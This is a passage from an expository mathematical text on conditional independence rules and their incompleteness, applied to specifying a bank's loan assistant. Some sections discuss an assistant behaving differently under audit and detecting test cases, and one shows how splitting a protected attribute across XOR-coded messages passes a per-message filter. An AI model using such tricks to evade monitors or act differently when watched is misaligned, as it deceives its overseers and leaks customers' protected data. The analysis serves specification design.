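The premises of contraction make both terms on the right zero, so the left side is also zero, which is the conclusion. Conversely, if the left side is zero, both terms on the right must be zero, because neither can be negative. The first term then gives decomposition and the second gives weak union. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, combines the three rules into one equivalence and notes that it also holds for linear independence of vectors and for separation in graphs.

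The semi-graphoid rules can even hold for utilities. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, defines the value of x given y as u(x, y) − u(y), the amount that x adds when y is already there. If shutting down adds 2 whatever the assistant has earned on its task, shutdown is "value independent" of the task. Vassend proves that this relation obeys the rules, provided that whenever a group of facts makes no difference to a value, no part of the group does either. The rules therefore cover the independence between preferences that Benavoli and colleagues wanted to remove, but not the condition of equal means behind utility indifference, which fails even the symmetry rule.

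### A guarantee from two constraints

Suppose the bank's auditors review some of the assistant's cases, and the bank wants the assistant to decide the same way whether or not a case is under review. Let Q be 1 if a case is under review and 0 if not, and let O be everything the assistant observes. The bank imposes two constraints. The first is that the observations must not reveal whether there is a review, and the second is that the decision may depend on the review only through the observations.

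1. Q ⊥ O (first constraint)
2. D ⊥ Q | O (second constraint)
3. Q ⊥ D | O (symmetry, from line 2)
4. Q ⊥ (O, D) (contraction, from lines 1 and 3)
5. Q ⊥ D (decomposition, from line 4)
6. Q ⊥ O | D (weak union, from line 4)

Line 5 gives the guarantee the bank wanted, that the offer rate is the same with and without a review. Line 6 also guarantees that the refusals auditors read are typical of all refusals. Dawid and Pearl were not writing about AI systems, so applying their rules to this specification is an inference. But the rules hold for all random variables, and therefore for any assistant that meets the two constraints.

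The second constraint is easy to meet if O contains everything that reaches the assistant, including its memory of earlier cases. The first is much harder, because invented test customers might have suspiciously round incomes or only a few days of transactions.

The auditors may also pick cases by choice, in which case Q has no probabilities. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, extend the notation to such variables. O ⊥ Q then means that O has the same distribution whatever the auditors choose, and the usual rules continue to hold under suitable conditions. Here one can check the result directly:

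p(o, d | q) = p(o | q) p(d | o, q) = p(o) p(d | o).

The right side does not contain q, so the choice makes no difference to the observations or the decision.

### Messages that are harmless one at a time

The first constraint has to hold for all the observations jointly, not just for each one separately. The same is true of the messages the assistant sends. Suppose the attribute S and a private coin K are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The assistant sends M₁ = K and M₂ = K XOR S, which is 1 if K and S differ and 0 if they agree. Each message on its own is independent of S, but the two together determine S, because S = M₁ XOR M₂.

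| S | K | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Each message is 1 half the time in either group, so I(S;M₁) = 0 and I(S;M₂) = 0. But the messages agree exactly when S = 0, so anyone who has both knows the customer's group:

I(S; (M₁, M₂)) = I(S;M₁) + I(S;M₂|M₁) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

Like the two-coin assistant, this example shows that S ⊥ M₁ and S ⊥ M₂ do not together imply S ⊥ (M₁, M₂). The rule that would allow this inference is called composition. *On the Conditional Independence Implication Problem* (Niepert, Van Gucht and Gyssens, 2014) derives composition from contraction and strong union. Strong union lets one add any condition to an independence, and it also fails in this example. Weak union allows the extra condition only if S was independent of the two messages jointly.

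Suppose the bank forbids the assistant to tell an outside lender which of two groups a customer belongs to, and a filter checks each outgoing message separately. Let S be a bit that records the group. The assistant can send a fair coin flip in one message and the exclusive-or of that flip and S in another. Both messages pass because neither reveals anything about S by itself, but two overseers who each saw one message could work out the group by combining their notes. Checking every pair of messages does not solve the problem either. With n messages, where n is at least 3, the assistant can send n − 1 independent coin flips and then the exclusive-or of all those flips and S. Any n − 1 of the messages reveal nothing about the group, but all n together reveal it.

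A specification should therefore say who could combine which messages, and require S ⊥ (M₁, …, Mₙ) for each such collection. Contraction reduces this to n steps: S ⊥ M₁, then S ⊥ M₂ | M₁, then S ⊥ M₃ | (M₁, M₂), and so on. With ten one-bit messages, the last step must hold for each of the 512 possible values of the first nine, and checking this takes far more data than testing each message separately for independence from S. Small leaks allowed at each step also add up, by the same chain rule.

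With two messages, an auditor might test four statements: S ⊥ M₁, S ⊥ M₂, S ⊥ M₂ | M₁ and S ⊥ M₁ | M₂. Boege observes that any three of them imply joint independence. Two are enough if contraction applies to them, as it does to S ⊥ M₁ and S ⊥ M₂ | M₁. In the example, the two unconditional statements are true and the two conditional ones are false.

Separate checks are enough for some families of distributions, including regular joint normal distributions, in which no variable is an exact linear combination of the others. This gives little assurance about an assistant that writes text, because it can easily compute an exclusive-or.

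### The intersection rule

Under a fifth rule, intersection, X ⊥ Y | (W, Z) and X ⊥ W | (Y, Z) together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. Pearl and colleagues state it for distributions in which every combination of values has positive probability. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states this condition as "if all events may occur, then they may occur together".

To see why the condition matters, leave out Z. The premises mean that

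p(x | y) = p(x | y, w) = p(x | w)

for every y and w that can occur together. If every y can occur with every w, we can hold w fixed and vary y. The right side stays the same, so p(x | y) is the same for every y. Hence X ⊥ Y, and contraction with the second premise gives X ⊥ (Y, W).

Now suppose each customer's file contains a district code and a branch code that always match, and the assistant decides by district. As with the copies discussed under causal irrelevance, both premises hold but the conclusion fails, here because combinations such as district 0 with branch 1 never occur. An auditor who removed one field at a time to see whether the decisions became harder to predict would wrongly conclude that neither field mattered.

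The two variables need not be exact copies. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B is A plus an error of at most 0.3. X is close to 10 if B is positive and close to 0 if B is negative. A does not determine B, but they always have the same sign, and only the sign affects X. Hence X ⊥ A | B and X ⊥ B | A, although X depends on both A and B.

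The intersection rule can hold even when some combinations of values are impossible. A weaker condition uses a graph with a dot for each value of Y and each value of W, and a line joining two dots if the values can occur together. Boege shows that if the graph is in one piece, the rule holds for every discrete X. If the graph is in several pieces, X may depend on which piece the values are in, but given the piece, X is independent of Y and W. Peters proves a similar result for continuous densities, and also shows that whenever there is more than one piece, the rule fails for some X.

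### Parity, separation and sufficiency

These rules explain a well-known conflict between fairness requirements. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe three families of criteria, each with a conditional independence statement at its centre:

- Parity: D ⊥ S. Offers are equally common in every group.
- Separation: D ⊥ S | Y. Offers are equally common among customers of each group who would repay, and likewise among those who would not.
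- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ S | D. Customers with the same decision are equally likely to repay, whatever their group.

For binary classifiers, Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* equates separation with equalised odds and sufficiency with calibration within each group. The bank's loan table at the start satisfies separation but not sufficiency, because among customers with an offer, 94% in group 0 would repay (32 of 34), compared with 73% in group 1 (16 of 22).

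| Requirements | What they force | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Parity and sufficiency | S ⊥ Y | None |
| Separation and sufficiency | S ⊥ Y and S ⊥ D | Some combinations of decision and outcome never occur, as with perfect predictions |
| Parity and separation | S ⊥ Y or D ⊥ Y | The outcome has three or more values |

Parity (S ⊥ D) and sufficiency (S ⊥ Y | D) are the premises of the contraction rule, which gives S ⊥ (D, Y). Decomposition then gives S ⊥ Y, meaning that repayment is independent of group. If the groups repay at different rates, no assistant can meet both requirements, even one that predicts repayment perfectly.

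Separation (S ⊥ D | Y) and sufficiency (S ⊥ Y | D) are the premises of intersection. If the rule applies, they imply S ⊥ (D, Y), so the attribute must be independent of the outcome and the decision jointly. With a binary outcome, Boege's condition fails only if the outcome is certain given each decision. Otherwise, some decision occurs with both outcomes and links them in the drawing. Every other decision is linked to at least one of those outcomes, so the whole drawing is connected. If repayment rates differ between groups, the two requirements are therefore incompatible whenever at least one customer who gets an offer would repay and another would not.

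Parity and separation need a short calculation. Let a₁ be the offer rate among customers who would repay and a₀ the rate among those who would not. Under separation these rates are the same in both groups. If a share r_s of group s would repay, then

P(D = 1 | S = s) = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) r_s.

In the loan table this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 for group 0 and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44 for group 1. Parity requires the two to be equal, which means that

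(a₁ − a₀)(r₀ − r₁) = 0.

Either the groups repay at the same rate, or the assistant is no more likely to make an offer to customers who would repay than to those who would not.

The argument fails if the outcome has three values. Suppose offers go to 80% of customers who repay in full, 50% of those who repay late and 20% of those who default. Let the shares of these three outcomes be 40%, 20% and 40% in group 0, and 20%, 60% and 20% in group 1. Half of each group then gets an offer, so parity and separation both hold even though the groups differ and the decision depends on the outcome.

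*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) adds another measure, the ratio of positive predictions to actual positive outcomes in each group. When groups differ in how common the outcome is, a predictor can equalize at most one of this ratio, the error rates used in separation, and the predictive values used in sufficiency, unless it is perfect or always gives the same answer. In the loan table, the ratio is 34/40 = 0.85 for group 0 and 22/20 = 1.1 for group 1.

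Carey and Wu trace the discovery of these conflicts to the public dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score's false positive rates differed between groups, while other researchers found that it satisfied predictive parity, a criterion related to sufficiency. These findings are compatible. If the groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect score that meets sufficiency must violate separation. A better algorithm can make fewer errors, but the conflict remains unless it makes none, so designers have to decide which requirement matters more, and why.

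### Specifications that force a constant decision

Independence statements are always consistent with each other, because they all hold when every variable is constant. A specification that is too strict can therefore still be satisfied, but only by useless systems.

The simplest case is the earlier conflict between auditors, who wanted each decision to be a function of the file X, and privacy officers, who wanted it to be independent of X. The rules give the same result as the entropies did, because Constantinou and Dawid let the groups in a statement overlap.

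1. D ⊥ X (privacy)
2. D ⊥ D | X (reproducibility)
3. D ⊥ (X, D) (contraction, from lines 1 and 2)
4. D ⊥ D (decomposition, from line 3)

Line 4 holds only if the decision is constant.

The conflict can also arise from a combination of reasonable requirements. Suppose the bank keeps two logs, L₁ and L₂. It wants to reconstruct every decision from either log, in case it loses the other. It also wants the logs to be independent, so that a thief who steals one learns nothing about the other. Constantinou and Dawid's version of decomposition lets us replace a variable in an independence statement with any function of it. The decision D is a function of L₁, so L₁ ⊥ L₂ gives D ⊥ L₂. D is also a function of L₂, so D ⊥ L₂ gives D ⊥ D, which means the decision is again constant.

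The decision could vary if the bank dropped any one of these three requirements. For example, if both logs are copies of the decision, either log is enough to reconstruct it, but the logs are not independent. The bank could instead require only that the two logs together be enough to reconstruct the decision. It could then use the trick that defeated the message filter, recording a fair coin flip in one log and the exclusive-or of that flip and the decision in the other. Neither log alone reveals the decision, and the logs are independent of each other if half of all customers get an offer.

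A designer should be careful with the intersection rule when a specification includes functional dependences. Boege notes that if a variable that is not constant is a function of another, some combinations of their values have probability zero, so the usual justification for the rule does not apply. In the district example, a designer who applied the rule anyway would conclude that the decision is independent of the two codes. Since the district determines the decision, the designer would then wrongly conclude that the decision is constant, although it varies between districts.

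### Testing a specification

To detect such problems, a designer has to state what the system must still be able to do. The bank might require that D depend on Y, because a lender needs an assistant that takes repayment into account. This requirement conflicts with the independence constraints exactly when those constraints imply D ⊥ Y. Koehler and Link note more generally, in *Saturated Conditional Independence with Fixed and Undetermined Sets of Incomplete Random Variables*, that an algorithm for the implication problem can also test whether a set of independence and dependence statements is consistent.

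If variables may have any number of values, the designer can test the required dependences one at a time. Suppose two distributions satisfy all the constraints, and D depends on Y in one while S depends on Y in the other. We can draw from each independently and combine each variable's two values into a pair. Conditional mutual information adds up across the two draws, so every independence constraint still holds and both dependences are present. But this turns a binary outcome into one with four values, which is why parity and separation allow either dependence with a binary outcome, but not both at once.

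For each unwelcome consequence, the designer can check whether the constraints imply it in two ways. The first is to try to derive it from the constraints using the rules. A derivation proves that the constraints imply the consequence, because the rules are valid for every distribution. The second is to look for a table of probabilities that satisfies the constraints but violates the consequence. One such table is enough to show that the constraints don't imply it, just as the four rows of coin flips were enough to show that composition doesn't always hold.

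Niepert and colleagues offer a quicker way to show that an implication fails. Each statement X ⊥ Y | Z has a list of every set of variables that contains all of Z but neither all of X nor all of Y. If a set on the conclusion's list is on none of the premises' lists, the premises do not imply the conclusion. Some approximations to this test run in polynomial time.

With the variables S, D and Y, for instance, the list for D ⊥ S | Y contains only {Y}. The list for D ⊥ S also contains the empty set, so separation alone does not imply parity. If the bank adds the premise S ⊥ Y, whose list contains the empty set and {D}, the premises' lists together cover the list for D ⊥ S, and the implication does hold. But an implication can pass this test and still be false. The lists for S ⊥ M₁ and S ⊥ M₂ together contain the empty set, {M₁} and {M₂}, which is the whole list for S ⊥ (M₁, M₂), but the coin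 flips are a counterexample to this implication. A designer who finds neither a derivation nor a counterexample still does not know whether an implication holds, because some valid implications do not follow from the semi-graphoid rules.

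## Why no finite set of rules is complete

In 1985 Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz conjectured that the semi-graphoid rules are complete, meaning that they are enough to derive every valid implication between conditional independence statements. Every general rule known at the time followed from them. If the conjecture had been right, a designer who could not derive a statement from a specification using these rules could have concluded that it does not follow.

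Milan Studený disproved Pearl's conjecture in 1989. He explains in *Attempts at Axiomatic Description of Conditional Independence* that Pearl had also stated a version that added the intersection rule and applied to distributions in which every combination of values has positive probability. One implication involving four variables refutes both versions.

### An implication that the rules miss

The bank again wants its two logs to be independent, L₁ ⊥ L₂. Suppose it knows four facts about the logs, the customer's group S and the button press B:

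- S ⊥ B
- S ⊥ B | (L₁, L₂)
- L₁ ⊥ L₂ | S
- L₁ ⊥ L₂ | B

Studený's rule gives L₁ ⊥ L₂. To prove it, write each conditional mutual information in terms of entropies and add the four together:

I(S;B) + I(S;B|L₁, L₂) + I(L₁;L₂|S) + I(L₁;L₂|B)
= H(S, L₁) + H(S, L₂) + H(B, L₁) + H(B, L₂) − H(S, B) − H(L₁, L₂) − H(S, B, L₁, L₂).

The second line stays the same if S and B change places with L₁ and L₂. It therefore also equals

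I(L₁;L₂) + I(L₁;L₂|S, B) + I(S;B|L₁) + I(S;B|L₂).

The four facts make the first sum zero, so this sum is zero too. None of its terms can be negative, so each is zero. Since the first term is zero, L₁ ⊥ L₂.

Symmetry is the only semi-graphoid rule that applies to these premises, and it merely swaps the two sides of each statement. Decomposition and weak union require a group of variables on one side of ⊥, and here there are only single variables. Contraction and intersection both require one variable that is independent of two different partners, but S appears only with B, and L₁ only with L₂.

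The bank can't drop the second fact, although it looks like the least important. Let S and B be independent fair coin flips, and let L₁ record 1 when both are 1 and L₂ record 1 when both are 0. Once S is known, one of the logs must read 0, so the logs are independent given S, and the same is true given B. But without conditioning on S or B, the logs are not independent, because each sometimes reads 1 but they never both do.

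### The cyclic family

Adding Studený's rule to the list does not complete it. In 1992 Studený proved that no finite list of rules is complete. Nooitgedagt (2008), in *Conditional Independence*, works out the proof in detail. It uses a family of implications, one for each number n of variables in a cycle. The premises are

X₀ ⊥ X₁ | X₂, X₀ ⊥ X₂ | X₃, …, X₀ ⊥ Xₙ₋₁ | Xₙ, X₀ ⊥ Xₙ | X₁.

Suppose X₀ is the customer's group and X₁, …, Xₙ are files that different departments keep. Each premise means that a file reveals nothing about the group to someone who already has the next file, where the file after Xₙ is X₁. The conclusion is that the reverse also holds, so X₀ ⊥ Xᵢ₊₁ | Xᵢ for every i.

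For the proof, split the information that two neighbouring files jointly carry about X₀ in two ways. By the chain rule, I(X₀; (Xᵢ, Xᵢ₊₁)) equals both sides of

I(X₀;Xᵢ₊₁) + I(X₀;Xᵢ|Xᵢ₊₁) = I(X₀;Xᵢ) + I(X₀;Xᵢ₊₁|Xᵢ).

Now add up these equations for all n positions in the cycle. The terms I(X₀;Xᵢ₊₁) on the left and I(X₀;Xᵢ) on the right have the same total, because each file appears exactly once on each side. They cancel, which leaves

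Σ I(X₀;Xᵢ|Xᵢ₊₁) = Σ I(X₀;Xᵢ₊₁|Xᵢ).

The premises make the left side zero. No term on the right can be negative, so all of them are zero, which is the conclusion.

Informally, each premise ensures that the next file carries at least as many bits about the group as the current one. Since the number of bits never falls and must return to its starting value after a full round, it stays the same throughout.

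This argument works only if the cycle is closed. Suppose X₀ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each file Xᵢ records the smaller of i and X₀.

| X₀ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bits about X₀ | 0 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 |

One can compute each of the first three files from the next, so the first three premises hold. The last premise, X₀ ⊥ X₄ | X₁, fails because X₁ is constant and X₄ determines X₀. Without this premise, the information about X₀ can keep rising. Here X₂ gives a reader of X₁ new information about X₀, and X₃ does the same for a reader of X₂. Renumbering the files gives a similar example for whichever premise is missing.

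### Why longer rules do not help

Nooitgedagt proves the stronger result that, for any n − 1 of the premises, there is a distribution whose only independences are those statements, their mirror images, and trivial ones that involve an empty group. So the n − 1 premises imply no other independences.

This distribution combines independent draws from several component distributions, as in the earlier test for required dependences. An independence holds in the combination only if it holds in every component, so each component must preserve the n − 1 premises and break some of the other independences. The distribution in the table above breaks the reversed statements between neighbours. A component in which all the files are copies of one bit that is correlated with X₀ breaks every unconditional independence and every independence between two files given X₀. Components in which three or four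 of the variables are fair bits with an even sum break the remaining independences.

Take any finite list of valid rules, and let m be the number of premises in the longest. Choose a cycle with n greater than m, and write down its n premises and their mirror images. Each application of a rule uses at most m of these statements, so it leaves out at least one premise of the cycle and its mirror image. The others all hold in the distribution just described. Since the rule is valid, its conclusion must hold there too, but every statement that holds there is already written down. Applying the rules therefore never adds a statement, so they cannot derive the cycle's conclusion, even though it follows from the premises.

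The semi-graphoid rules have at most two premises each, so they cannot derive what follows from a cycle of three files. But they are complete when there are only two constraints. *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence* (Studený, 2020) describes a theorem by Matúš that for any two independence statements, some distribution satisfies exactly the statements that the semi-graphoid rules derive from them.

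### What a rule-based checker can establish

Applying these theorems to a safety specification is again an inference, but they suggest that a checker built on a fixed finite set of rules can miss some of the specification's consequences. Any property the checker derives holds in every system that meets the specification, but a property it fails to derive may also hold in all of them.

If the checker misses a guarantee, such as the independence of the two logs, the bank may add a constraint it did not need. It is worse if the checker misses an unwelcome consequence, such as the decision having to be constant, because the bank may spend a long time trying to build a useful assistant that cannot exist. A designer should therefore ask for a counterexample before relying on the absence of a consequence.

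A checker may also stop before finding a derivation that exists. According to Studený, Matúš showed that the number of steps in a semi-graphoid derivation can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Algebra on entropies is stronger than applying a fixed set of rules, and it would confirm the result about the logs and every member of the cyclic family. But Li notes that Zhang and Yeung found valid inequalities between entropies that do not follow from conditional mutual information being non-negative.

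For a fixed number of variables, there are only finitely many independence statements and hence finitely many implications between them, but finding out which implications are valid is difficult. Matúš and Studený began this work for four variables that each take finitely many values, and Matúš completed it in 1999. Every possible pattern of independences among four such variables is an intersection of some of 120 basic patterns. A checker for a four-variable specification could therefore test an implication by going through those 120. The implication is valid exactly when every basic pattern that contains all the constraints also contains the consequence.

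### Gaussian and binary variables

The list of valid implications also depends on which distributions the variables may have. Sullivant (2007), in *Gaussian Conditional Independence Relations Have No Finite Complete Characterization*, considers n jointly normal variables, with n at least 4, none of which is an exact linear combination of the others. The premises again run round a cycle:

X₁ ⊥ X₂ | X₃, X₂ ⊥ X₃ | X₄, …, Xₙ ⊥ X₁ | X₂.

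Together they imply that all neighbours are independent outright: X₁ ⊥ X₂, X₂ ⊥ X₃, and so on. Sullivant proves this with the algebra of polynomial ideals, but there is a shorter argument. Let ρ(i, j) be the correlation between Xᵢ and Xⱼ. For normal variables, each premise is equivalent to

ρ(i, i+1) = ρ(i, i+2) × ρ(i+1, i+2).

If we multiply these equations together around the cycle, every correlation between neighbours appears once on each side. If none were zero, they would cancel, and the product of the correlations ρ(i, i+2) would be 1. That is impossible, since each ρ(i, i+2) lies strictly between −1 and 1. So some pair of neighbours has correlation zero. The equations then make the correlation of the preceding pair zero as well, and so on around the cycle until every pair of neighbours has correlation zero.

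Again, every premise is necessary. With four variables, let the correlations between neighbours be 0.008, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.0016, and let the other two correlations be 0.2. Three of the four premises hold, but no two neighbours are independent. Sullivant concludes that no finite list of rules is complete for Gaussian variables either.

The Gaussian implication does not hold for all variables. If X₁ to Xₙ are all copies of one coin flip, every premise holds, but no two copies are independent. The premises hold because any one copy determines the others. A designer who treated such variables as jointly normal would derive a guarantee that the system does not meet.

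Binary variables obey extra rules. Studený gives one for three binary variables: if X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Y | Z, then X is independent of the pair (Y, Z) or Y is independent of the pair (X, Z). This rule explains the earlier conflict between parity (D ⊥ S) and separation (D ⊥ S | Y), since together they force the outcome Y to be independent of either the group or the decision. The rule can fail when Z has four values, for example when X and Y are independent coin flips and Z records both.

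The extra rules do not make a finite description possible. *Classes of Gaussian, Discrete and Binary Representable Independence Models* (Šimeček, 2006) proves that no finite set of "forbidden minors" characterises the patterns of independence that binary variables can have, and the same holds for Gaussian and discrete variables. A forbidden minor is a pattern that must never remain after conditioning on some of the variables and ignoring others.

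### The database counterpart

Database theory has a similar relation, embedded multivalued dependency, that depends on which combinations of values occur, not how often. X ⊥ Y | Z holds in a table if, whenever two rows agree on Z, some row has the same Z, the X of the first row and the Y of the second. In the earlier loan table, every combination of group and decision occurs, so D and S are independent in this sense, even though the two groups got offers at different rates. A bank uses this relation if it requires only that an outside lender can never rule out either group, which is weaker than requiring that the lender learn nothing.

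Parker and Parsaye-Ghomi showed in 1980 that the database relation has no finite complete set of rules either. *On Axiomatization of Probabilistic Conditional Independencies* (Wong and Wang, 2013) outlines a later proof by Sagiv and Walecka that uses the same cyclic family, but with sets of possible values instead of bits. Each premise ensures that any group compatible with the next file is also compatible with the current one. The set of compatible groups therefore never grows from one file to the next, so after a full cycle the sets must all be equal.

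Wong and Wang treat the database relation as a special case of the probabilistic one and conclude that the probabilistic one has no finite complete set of rules. The conclusion is right, but this step needs more support. Some implications are valid only for probabilities and others only for databases, an observation Li credits to Studený.

Studený's rule about the logs is an implication that fails for databases. Suppose the logs of the earlier example record only some of the cases they are meant to record, so that these six rows are possible:

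| S | B | L₁ | L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four premises hold in the database sense, but L₁ ⊥ L₂ fails because no row has a 1 in both logs. However, no assignment of positive probabilities to the six rows satisfies all four premises. Let p₀₁ be the probability that S = 0 and B = 1, and define p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₁₁ similarly. Then S ⊥ B requires p₀₀ p₁₁ = p₀₁ p₁₀. Keeping only the cases where both logs read 0 removes some of the cases counted in p₀₀ and p₁₁ but none of those counted in p₀₁ and p₁₀. This makes the left side smaller than the right, so S ⊥ B | (L₁, L₂) fails.

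One implication that is valid only in databases has the premises K₁ ⊥ K₂, R₁ ⊥ M | K₁, R₂ ⊥ M | K₂ and R₁ ⊥ R₂ | M, and the conclusion R₁ ⊥ R₂. For any two rows r and r′, the first premise gives a row t with the K₁ of r and the K₂ of r′. Since r and t share K₁, the second premise gives a row u with the R₁ of r and the M of t. Since t and r′ share K₂, the third premise gives a row v with the R₂ of r′ and the M of t. Since u and v share M, the fourth premise gives a row with the R₁ of r and the R₂ of r′, as the conclusion requires.

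With probabilities, the conclusion can fail. Let K₁ and K₂ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Let M equal K₁ if the two agree, and be a separate fair coin flip between 1 and −1 if they do not. Whatever M is, let R₁ and R₂ take each pair of values ±1 with probability

(1 + 0.4 K₁R₁ + 0.4 K₂R₂ + 0.04 R₁R₂) / 4.

R₁ then depends on M only through K₁, and R₂ only through K₂. Given M, R₁ and R₂ each average 0.2M and their product averages 0.04, as independence requires. But without conditioning on M, R₁ and R₂ each average zero, while their product still averages 0.04. They therefore agree 52% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if they were independent.

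The database implication adapts an example from Naumov and Nicholls's *R.E. Axiomatization of Conditional Independence* (2013), which uses this way of adding rows to build a complete but infinite set of rules. The rules are symmetry, decomposition and one rule for each "diagram", a graph that begins with two rows and gains a new row each time a premise supplies one. A computer can list all the diagrams, and therefore all the rules. *Independence Logic and Abstract Independence Relations* (2014) points out that a complete set of rules that a computer can list had to exist, because the database relation can be translated into first-order logic, which has a complete proof system.

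Naumov and Nicholls's result covers tables that may have infinitely many rows, and statements whose three groups of variables do not overlap. They leave open the case of overlapping groups, which would bring in functional dependence. A program that worked through their list would eventually confirm any valid database implication, but there is no limit on how long it might take. For random variables with finitely many values, Li's undecidability theorem rules out even an infinite list of this kind.

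## Why no algorithm decides what a set of constraints implies

An algorithm for the implication problem need not work from a finite list of rules. It could use a different method for each number of variables, or test a specification without using derivations. Li proved in 2022 (published in a journal in 2023) that no algorithm always gives the right answer.

Li's theorem covers the general implication problem, in which the groups in each statement do not overlap and each variable can take any finite number of values. The theorem still holds if variables may take countably many values, because the premises in the proof allow only finitely many.

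The proof starts from a problem in algebra that no algorithm can solve. Li rewrites each instance as an independence implication with the same answer, so an algorithm that decided these implications would also solve the algebra problem. The approach comes from Herrmann's 1995 proof that the database relation described above is undecidable. Li had to change the details because some implications are valid only for databases and others only for probabilities.

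### Three variables that must be uniform

The building block is a set of three variables that are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. The attribute S, button B and decision D of the two-coin assistant are an example. These conditions force each variable to be uniform, meaning all its values are equally likely, and all three to have the same number of values.

To see why, call the variables Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, and pick any value y₂ of Y₂ and any value y₃ of Y₃. Because Y₂ and Y₃ are independent, these two values sometimes occur together, along with some value y₁ of Y₁. When Y₁ = y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ determine each other, so y₂ and y₃ occur in the same cases and are equally likely. Y₂ and Y₃ are each independent of Y₁, so these are also their overall probabilities, and p(y₂) = p(y₃). Since this is true for every choice of y₂ and y₃, all the values of both variables have the same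 probability. The same argument applies to Y₁ if we exchange the roles of the variables.

The conditions fail if the coin is biased. Suppose S is fair but B equals 1 in 60% of cases. The assistant makes an offer when S and B differ, so it makes offers to 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. D is then no longer independent of S.

The conditions allow each variable to take more than two values. For example, Y₁ and Y₂ could be independent and uniform on 0, 1 and 2, with Y₃ the remainder when Y₁ + Y₂ is divided by 3. Each variable could also take a million values, and the proof depends on this number not being fixed.

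### Seven variables that behave like addition

If we write the value of Y₃ for each pair of values of Y₁ and Y₂ in a square table, every value appears once in each row and column, as in a sudoku. Addition produces such tables, but with five or more values, some tables cannot be turned into addition by relabelling. Li excludes these exceptions with seven variables: A₁, A₂, A₃, A₁₂, A₁₃, A₂₃ and A₁₂₃. The subscripts are only names, chosen because A₁₂ will turn out to be the sum of A₁ and A₂.

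There are two requirements. A₁, A₂ and A₃ must be mutually independent, and each of the following triples must satisfy the conditions of the previous section:

- A₁, A₂, A₁₂
- A₁, A₃, A₁₃
- A₂, A₃, A₂₃
- A₁, A₂₃, A₁₂₃
- A₂, A₁₃, A₁₂₃
- A₃, A₁₂, A₁₂₃

With bits, we can let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be fair coin flips and use exclusive-or as addition, so that 1 + 1 = 0.

| A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₁₂ | A₁₃ | A₂₃ | A₁₂₃ |
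|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eight rows are equally likely, and each of the six triples contains an even number of 1s in every row.

The six triples are six of the seven lines of the Fano plane, a figure of seven points with three on each line. The seventh line is A₁₂, A₁₃, A₂₃. In the table these three also contain an even number of 1s, so any two determine the third. If we add remainders on division by 3 instead, the three sums are mutually independent. Li leaves this triple unconstrained so that the conditions fit both the Fano plane and the "non-Fano" figure, which lacks the seventh line.

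Li proves that any seven variables that meet the conditions behave like addition in an abelian group. An abelian group is a set with an addition that obeys a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). It has a zero, and every element has a negative. Renaming a variable's values does not affect independence, so Li chooses names for which adding zero changes nothing and a single addition table gives all the sums.

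The laws then follow from the different ways to compute A₁₂₃. Computing it from A₁₂ and A₃ gives (a + b) + c, and computing it from A₁ and A₂₃ gives a + (b + c). These results must agree for all a, b and c, because A₁, A₂ and A₃ are independent and so every combination of their values occurs. Computing it from A₁₃ and A₂ gives (a + c) + b, and setting a = 0 shows that b + c = c + b. Subtraction is possible because A₁₂ and A₂ determine A₁.

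Conversely, every finite abelian group arises this way, from three independent uniform draws from the group and their sums. A list of independence statements can therefore refer to all finite abelian groups at once.

### Maps and the word problem

An endomorphism is a map g from a group to itself that respects addition, meaning that g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). In the group of pairs of bits, added place by place, one endomorphism swaps the two bits and another replaces the second bit with 0. The latter has no inverse because it sends both 10 and 11 to 10.

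Li represents a map g by the variable M = A₁ − g(A₂). An independence statement cannot contain this formula, so Li looks for conditions that only variables of this form satisfy. M must be uniform with as many values as A₁, and M and A₁ must determine each other once A₂ is known. A helper variable, intended to be A₁ + A₃ − g(A₂), ensures that M = A₁ + c(A₂) for some function c. A second helper, intended to be A₁ − g(A₂ + A₃), ensures that c(a + b) = c(a) + c(b), so the map g = −c preserves addition.

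It is now possible to express that one map follows another. Let M₁ = A₁ − g(A₂) and M₂ = A₂ − h(A₃). Then

M₁ + g(M₂) = A₁ − g(A₂) + g(A₂) − g(h(A₃)) = A₁ − g(h(A₃)).

M₁ and M₂ together determine the right side, which represents the map "first h, then g". Li proves that they do not determine A₁ − k(A₃) for any other map k, so the equation k = gh is equivalent to a functional dependence. More helper variables translate between representations that use different pairs of the A's.

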